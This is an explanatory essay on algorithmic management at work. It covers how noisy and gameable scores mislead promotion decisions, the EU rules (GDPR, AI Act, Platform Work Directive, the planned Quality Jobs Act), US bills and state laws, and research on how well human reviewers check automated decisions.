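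If the company promotes everyone who scores 2 or more points above average, it promotes 37 people. Six of them are average, and five of the 16 best people are not promoted. A stricter cutoff does not remove the problem, because higher scores are likely to contain more luck. The one person who scores 4 points above average is really only 2 points above. Likewise, if the company dismisses the 37 people who score 2 or more points below average, it dismisses six average workers.

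The errors in this example are random, so a second independent assessment would catch some of them. The problem is worse when staff adapt to the grader. Suppose a company scores 512 employees from their written self-assessments, and a self-assessment gets an extra point if the grader's own model wrote it. Half the employees use the model this way, and both halves have the same spread of ability.

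| | Write their own | Use the grader's model |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 256 | 256 |
| Score 2 or more | 37 | 93 |
| Average true advantage of those who do | 1.14 points | 0.75 points |

The company promotes two and a half times as many people who used the model as people who wrote their own assessments, and those it promotes from the model group are weaker on average. If it decides too many people are passing and raises the bar to 3, it promotes 37 people who used the model and 9 who didn't. People who write their own assessments then have a strong reason to use the model instead.

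Once everybody uses the model, everybody has the extra point and the ranking returns to what it was, but average scores are higher, which may look like progress. People will still differ in how well they tailor their work to the grader. If that skill varies as much as true performance and is unrelated to it, someone who scores 2 points above the mean has an expected true performance only two-thirds of a point above it. Weaker performers have the most to gain from learning the skill. If they put more effort into learning it, so that the skill and true performance have a correlation of −0.5, the figure falls to half a point.

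## European and American rules for automated managers

An employee who thinks software has marked her down unfairly has to find out that her employer used it, learn why it gave that score and get someone to correct it. How much the law helps her depends on where she works and what kind of software it is. The European Union has three relevant laws, covering personal data, artificial intelligence and work arranged through apps. The third gives workers the most protection, but it doesn't cover ordinary employees, and only four of the 27 member states wrote it into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026. The United States has no federal law on automated management, though some states and cities have passed their own. Most of these European and American rules let employers measure work but regulate how they use the results, unlike the ban of 1915, which stopped supervisors in government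 shops from timing workers at all.

### Decisions that software makes alone

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal effects or affect them in a similarly serious way. Dismissal clearly has such an effect, but a single written warning may not. An employer may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, the law authorises it or the worker explicitly consents. Regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer, so employers can seldom rely on consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, workers can give their side, contest the result and ask for a person to intervene. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

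A worker can also ask for a copy of her data and, where software alone made a decision, for meaningful information about the logic behind it. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what this information must include, in a case about a customer whom a phone company had turned down because of a credit score. The company that calculated the score had to explain how it had used the customer's data in terms the customer could understand, and a formula alone was not enough. If the company claimed that the information included trade secrets, a court or regulator had to weigh them against the customer's rights.

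Most disputes are about whether a decision was "solely" automated, and Uber lost on this point in the Amsterdam appeal over drivers' closed accounts. In a related ruling in December 2023, the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning would seem to apply to a call centre that buys scores from a vendor and rarely changes them, although the case was not about work.

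Even read generously, the GDPR leaves out much of what workers complain about. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that a system can comply with data protection rules while imposing unreasonable targets, unfair schedules and excessive pressure. A picker can use the GDPR to correct a wrong scan count, but not to argue that a target of 400 items an hour is too high.

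The right to a copy of one's data may also become weaker. The Commission's proposed changes to digital law, the Digital Omnibus, would let a company refuse requests that it considers abusive because they serve some purpose other than data protection. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports a European Trade Union Institute study that concludes the package weakens the rights of all workers in the EU. The institute is on the union side, but its concern is understandable, because the British drivers who gave their Uber records to the Oxford researchers used the same kind of request to find out about their pay.

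### The AI Act's ban and its postponed duties

The AI Act of 2024 has two parts that matter most to employers. The first, in force since 2 February 2025, bans them from using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.

The Commission's guidelines confine the ban to software that works from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. A call centre therefore may not analyse an agent's voice to detect anger, but it may analyse the customer's voice or judge mood from the written transcript alone. The ban does little for an agent whose employer marks her down because the customer sounded unhappy. It also does nothing about other faults in call scoring, such as mistakes with accents.

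The second part covers AI that the Act classes as high-risk, including systems that employers use to hire, promote or dismiss people, to allocate tasks according to their behaviour or personal traits, or to monitor and evaluate their performance. The company that makes the software has most of the duties, including testing it, documenting it and designing it so that people can oversee it. Pape (2026), in *Towards a quality jobs act*, a briefing for the European Parliament, notes that employers have far fewer. Mainly, they must tell workers before using such a system and assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee it. Someone seriously harmed by a decision involving a high-risk system can demand an explanation of the system's role, but the Act does not oblige the employer to reconsider the decision.

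These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, partly because of industry concerns, according to Mondaq's *Employers Set to Benefit from Proposed Changes to EU AI Act*. They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027, and workers have no claim under them until then.

### The directive on platform work

The strongest rules are in the European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). It covers companies that organise paid work through an app or website, such as ride-hailing and delivery firms. Much of the public argument has been about employment status, because the directive requires courts to presume that a worker is an employee when the facts point to direction and control, unless the company proves otherwise. Most of its rules on algorithmic management also protect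 the self-employed.

The directive defines an "automated decision-making system" as any system that takes or supports, by electronic means, a decision that significantly affects the worker. The system does not have to be AI, so a fixed rule in a spreadsheet can qualify. Companies may not process data on workers' emotional state or private conversations, collect data while workers are not working or offering to work, or try to predict whether someone will join a union.

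Companies must also explain in writing what their systems take into account, including the main parameters, their relative importance and how a worker's own behaviour affects the result. This requirement covers pay for individual jobs, among other decisions. A ride-hailing company that lowered its offers to drivers who rarely refuse one would have to disclose that past acceptances affect the price. Such disclosures would largely settle whether the apps tailor pay to each driver, though drivers would still not see what their colleagues were offered.

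Workers' representatives can bring in an expert of their choice when a company plans to introduce or substantially change such a system. A company with more than 250 workers in the country must pay the expert's reasonable costs. In 1914, Taylor said a sensible company would pay for a union's expert, but he left that choice to the company.

A directive requires governments to pass their own laws. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), a Hungarian summary of a survey by the news site EUobserver. About ten other states had finished consultations or published a plan. Malta and Cyprus already had laws on the employment status of platform workers, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights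 Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026), published the day before the deadline, counted three states and left out Lithuania. On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026).

The delay matters because a worker cannot normally enforce a directive against a private company until her own country has passed a law implementing it. A courier in Berlin therefore still relies on the GDPR. Germany's upper house had asked the government for a draft law before the deadline and, according to *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026), suggested making delivery platforms employ their riders directly. Many riders there work for subcontractors. The directive requires governments to give them the same protection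 as those who work directly for a platform, but a rider first has to establish which company suspended him.

### One suspension under the directive

Suppose an app in Italy records a courier's phone jumping three kilometres in a minute and flags him for faking his location. Suppose also that Italian law gives him exactly what the directive requires.

Software may flag a courier, but a human must decide whether to suspend him. The company must give the courier written reasons no later than the day the suspension takes effect, and name a contact person with the training and authority to discuss the facts. If he asks for a review, the company has two weeks to send a precise written answer that supports its conclusion. These rules would have helped the London drivers who sued Uber a good deal, since they never learned which trips had looked suspicious.

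The deadlines for correcting and reviewing decisions are poorly coordinated. A company that has infringed a worker's rights must correct the decision within two weeks of making it, but it has two weeks to answer a worker's request for review, counted from the request. If a courier waits ten days before asking for a review, the answer is due on day 24, ten days after the deadline for correction. The GDPR also gives the company a month to send him his data, so he may have to argue that his phone's signal was faulty before he has seen the location record.

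A worker whose account is restored may still have lost two weeks' earnings. The directive entitles workers to compensation for the damage when a company breaks the rules, and a court can order the company to disclose evidence, including confidential evidence. Companies that break the rules on algorithmic management can face fines as high as those under the GDPR. The right to review does not extend to self-employed people whom an earlier EU law on online marketplaces treats as business users, an exception that could matter a lot.

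Decisions that take effect gradually are harder to contest. Wang describes freelancers on sites such as Taskrabbit and Upwork who stay available for months while invitations from clients dwindle. A fall in the search ranking can do as much harm as a suspension. The directive covers decisions about access to work, so a freelancer could ask for an explanation, but she would have no way to know on which day she had been harmed.

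### The employee warned by a simple rule

Suppose a warehouse program issues a written warning whenever an employee goes 30 minutes without a scan, and a manager approves each warning with a click. One employee gets a warning for time spent helping a colleague with a jammed conveyor.

She can't use the directive, because the warehouse is not a digital labour platform. The AI Act probably doesn't help her either. It defines AI as a system that infers from its inputs how to produce an output, and its preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people, such as a program that counts to thirty. That leaves the GDPR, but under it the employer can argue that the manager made the decision and that a warning is not serious enough to count.

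| | Courier suspended by an app | Call-centre agent who loses a bonus to an AI score | Warehouse employee warned under a fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law that adds most | Platform Work Directive | AI Act, from December 2027 | GDPR |
| Must a person decide? | Yes | No, but a trained person must oversee the system | Usually, if the effect is serious |
| Right to reasons | In writing, by the day it takes effect | The AI's role, if the effect is serious | The logic, if software decided alone and the effect is serious |
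| Deadline for answering an appeal | Two weeks | None | A month, if the GDPR right applies |

The GDPR also protects the courier and the agent. The warehouse employee has rights that a self-employed courier lacks. In most EU countries she can challenge an unfair dismissal, and EU safety law requires her employer to assess risks to her health, which would include a dangerous pace of work. But a court may not hear about the rule until she has lost her job after several warnings.

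Much workplace software may fall into this gap. Stan (2026), in *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance*, reports that most of the tools in the OECD's survey of employers were not AI. An employer who replaces a machine-learning system with a crude fixed limit may escape the Act's duties while treating staff no better.

### The Quality Jobs Act and the employers' case against it

The European Parliament asked in December 2025 for a directive on algorithmic management in all workplaces. The Commission plans to cover this in a Quality Jobs Act, along with subcontracting, workplace safety and other matters. A second round of consultation with unions and employers closed on 28 September 2026. The consultation's aims included making automated decisions more transparent and protecting employees from excessive monitoring, according to the European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase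 consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026). The Commission had not proposed the Act by 5 December. The proposal was expected on 15 December, according to *Euroopassa tarvitaan panostuksia työn laatuun* (2026) by Finunions, the Finnish unions' office in Brussels.

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2026) wants binding law. Aloisi and De Stefano propose that employers assess a system's risks before and during its use, that workers get an independent review, and that employers remain responsible for software they buy. They also want unions to be able to bargain over whether and how an employer introduces such a system. *Regulating AI at Work* (2026), published at Oxford, proposes a ban on automated dismissal and a right to accurate decisions based on valid methods. The right to accuracy would go further than current law because workers could challenge the measure itself. For example,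 an agent whose accent lowers her score could challenge the scoring method, which would help her more than a clear explanation of how the software reached the score.

BusinessEurope (2026), which represents employers, replied that new law is unnecessary. It listed ten EU laws that already govern AI at work and asked for a single guide to them. It argued that new requirements would delay the use of AI and widen Europe's productivity gap with other regions, and that smaller firms especially need low compliance costs. It called the Platform Work Directive too prescriptive and a poor model for other rules, because legislators had designed it for a very specific type of company. It also said that algorithmic management is already part of companies' routines, well beyond AI, and that new rules would disrupt them.

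The complaint about complexity is fair, because a firm that uses one program to plan shifts and another to score calls may have to work out which of the ten laws apply to each. But the last argument weakens the first, since the AI Act cannot be sufficient if much of the software is not AI. BusinessEurope gave no estimate of compliance costs. It cited a survey in which 70 per cent of Europeans thought that robots and AI at work improve productivity, but that has little bearing on whether software should discipline people. Under rules on explanations and appeals, firms could still use AI to plan routes or draft replies, and most of the gains presumably come from uses like these.

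### American bills and laws

American unions can demand bargaining over wages, hours and working conditions, but federal labour law does not clearly require employers to bargain over algorithmic management, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *Significant Decisions*. Independent contractors, including most app drivers, have no such bargaining rights.

Representative Suzanne Bonamici introduced the *No Robot Bosses Act* in the US House of Representatives on 3 December 2025, and it has not advanced since. The bill would forbid employers to rely solely on automated systems for decisions such as hiring, pay, scheduling and dismissal. It would also require tests for accuracy and discrimination, an independent test every year with public results, human review and a right to appeal. According to congress.wiki's summary of the bill, publishing the data could expose trade secrets or private information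 about applicants and workers.

The bill's definition covers any software or process that uses computation "in whole or in part" to make or aid a decision. This includes the warehouse program, but also an ordinary spreadsheet. The European directive limits this problem of breadth by reserving the rights to an explanation and a review for decisions that significantly affect the worker. Its data limits, safety rules and basic disclosure duty also apply to automated systems that affect workers in any other way.

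In 2025, California's legislature passed SB 7, which would have required employers to give written notice of automated decision systems and barred them from relying solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer who relied mainly on the system would have needed a person to review its output and gather other relevant information, such as a supervisor's evaluation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 13 October 2025. He agreed that workers needed protection, but objected that the bill would impose notices on businesses that used even harmless tools and that its restrictions were too broad.

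California's regulators had already adopted narrower rules. Civil rights regulations in force since 1 October 2025 confirm that the state's discrimination law applies to automated systems in employment, and they require employers to keep the related data for four years. The state privacy agency's rules on automated decisions require larger businesses to give notice before they use software for decisions such as pay, promotion or dismissal, and to explain on request how it works. Businesses that already use such software must comply from 1 January 2027. Workers can opt out in some cases, unless the employer offers an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

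The privacy rules apply only if the software replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. A person counts as involved if they know how to interpret the output, consider it together with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. This describes a reviewer much better than "a human in the loop" does. Because an employer with such a reviewer need not give the notice, employers have a reason to claim they have one.

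Illinois and New York City have concentrated on discrimination. Since January 2026 Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against protected groups, and required them to tell workers when they use it for decisions such as hiring, discipline and discharge. Since July 2023 New York City has required a yearly bias audit of automated tools that employers use for hiring and promotion. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers there for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found 18 published audits. The law covers only tools that substantially help or replace a person's judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool qualifies. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the other 373 had broken the law, used a tool it did not cover or used no automated tool.

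*When 'Bossware' Manages Workers* (Tung, Sonn and colleagues, 2025), the National Employment Law Project's policy agenda, treats surveillance and automated decisions as a single problem. The state laws on warehouse quotas come closer to this approach than the discrimination laws do, because they deal with the pace of work itself.

### What the surveys and the German experiment can show

The OECD asked managers at more than 6,000 firms in the United States, Japan, France, Germany, Italy and Spain which software they used. In the American firms, 67 per cent said they used software to sanction workers, compared with 4 per cent in the European firms. Stan attributes the gap to the difference in law.

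The OECD's definition includes software that only partly automates a task, so a program that notifies a supervisor about a late arrival could count alongside one that suspends people. The survey therefore does not show that two-thirds of American firms let software punish workers on its own. Managers in different countries may also differ in what they call a sanction, or in what they are willing to admit.

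A gap of 63 points is too large to dismiss as an effect of wording, though. In the European firms, 79 per cent of managers reported at least one kind of algorithmic management tool, so a lack of software does not explain the gap. These firms seem to use the tools for other tasks. The GDPR could explain this, but so could works councils or Europe's dismissal laws, which are much stricter than those in most American states. A survey taken once in each country cannot separate these causes.

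Surveys of workers, such as the one Mariscal De Gante Martin and Villani of the EU's Joint Research Centre (JRC) analysed, can show how people managed by such software feel. Aloisi and De Stefano mention a Eurofound study that associates algorithmic performance monitoring with job strain, exhaustion and conflict between work and family. These studies compare different people at one time, so they cannot establish what would happen to the same people if their employer switched the software off. They are also poor evidence on the laws, because workers seldom know whether their employers comply.

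In an OECD experiment in three German firms, consulting workers preserved the productivity gains from new technology and improved job quality, according to Aloisi and De Stefano. This counts against the employers' claim that giving workers a say must reduce output. A survey comparing employers who do and don't consult workers would be much weaker evidence of cause and effect, because good employers are probably more likely to consult.

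Three firms is a small sample, however, and firms that agree to such an experiment may already get on well with their staff. German works councils have a legal right to co-decide on technology that can monitor behaviour or performance, and deadlocks go to a conciliation board, so workers know that their employer can't simply ignore them. Consultation might achieve less in an American warehouse, where the employer can ignore workers, as employers could once unions lost the leverage that had supported joint time study.

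### When human reviewers catch mistakes

Nearly all of these rules rely on a person who checks the software. Companies rarely publish how often their reviewers overturn a sanction, and that figure alone would not show how accurate the reviewers are. Suppose software flags 1,000 couriers for fraud and is wrong about 100 of them. A reviewer who approves every flag is right 90 per cent of the time, while one who overturns 20 looks more active but still misses at least 80 innocent couriers. To measure its reviewers' accuracy, the company would have to include cases whose correct outcome it already knows.

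The best evidence that reviewers can catch errors comes from child welfare rather than employment. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, studied staff in Pennsylvania who screened calls about child abuse with the help of a risk score. A technical fault had made some scores wrong. The staff did not know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong. They had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could see when a score made no sense.

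Reviewers who see little beyond the software's output make worse decisions. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose between job applicants with advice from simulated AI. Without biased advice, they picked applicants of different races equally often. When the advice favoured one race, they followed it in up to 90 per cent of cases. The participants were not professional recruiters, and nobody's job depended on their choices, but professionals can become careless too. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested 181 recruiters and found that those with a better AI put in less effort and judged applications less accurately than those with a weaker one.

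Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help where people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better. So human review is not worth having for its own sake. A manager who can replay a call or a supervisor who knows that the conveyor jammed has something to add to the score, but someone in another city who sees only "location irregularity: high" does not.

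Reviewing the 1,000 flagged couriers takes 67 hours at four minutes a case and 333 hours at 20 minutes, which might be enough time to look at the route and telephone the courier. If the longer review caught all 100 mistakes and the shorter one caught none, each mistake caught would take about 2.7 extra hours, or €80 at €30 an hour. If the longer review caught only half of them, each would cost €160. Most couriers would lose more than that in two weeks without work, but the company does not pay for that loss unless the law requires it to.

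A reviewer also has to be able to disagree with the software without being punished. The manager in Amazon's warehouse who excused 14 idle minutes had the authority to excuse more, but he worked for the company that had set the limit. The Platform Work Directive protects people who oversee automated systems from dismissal or discipline for doing so. It does not require them to come from outside the company, and a reviewer can approve every case without facing a penalty.
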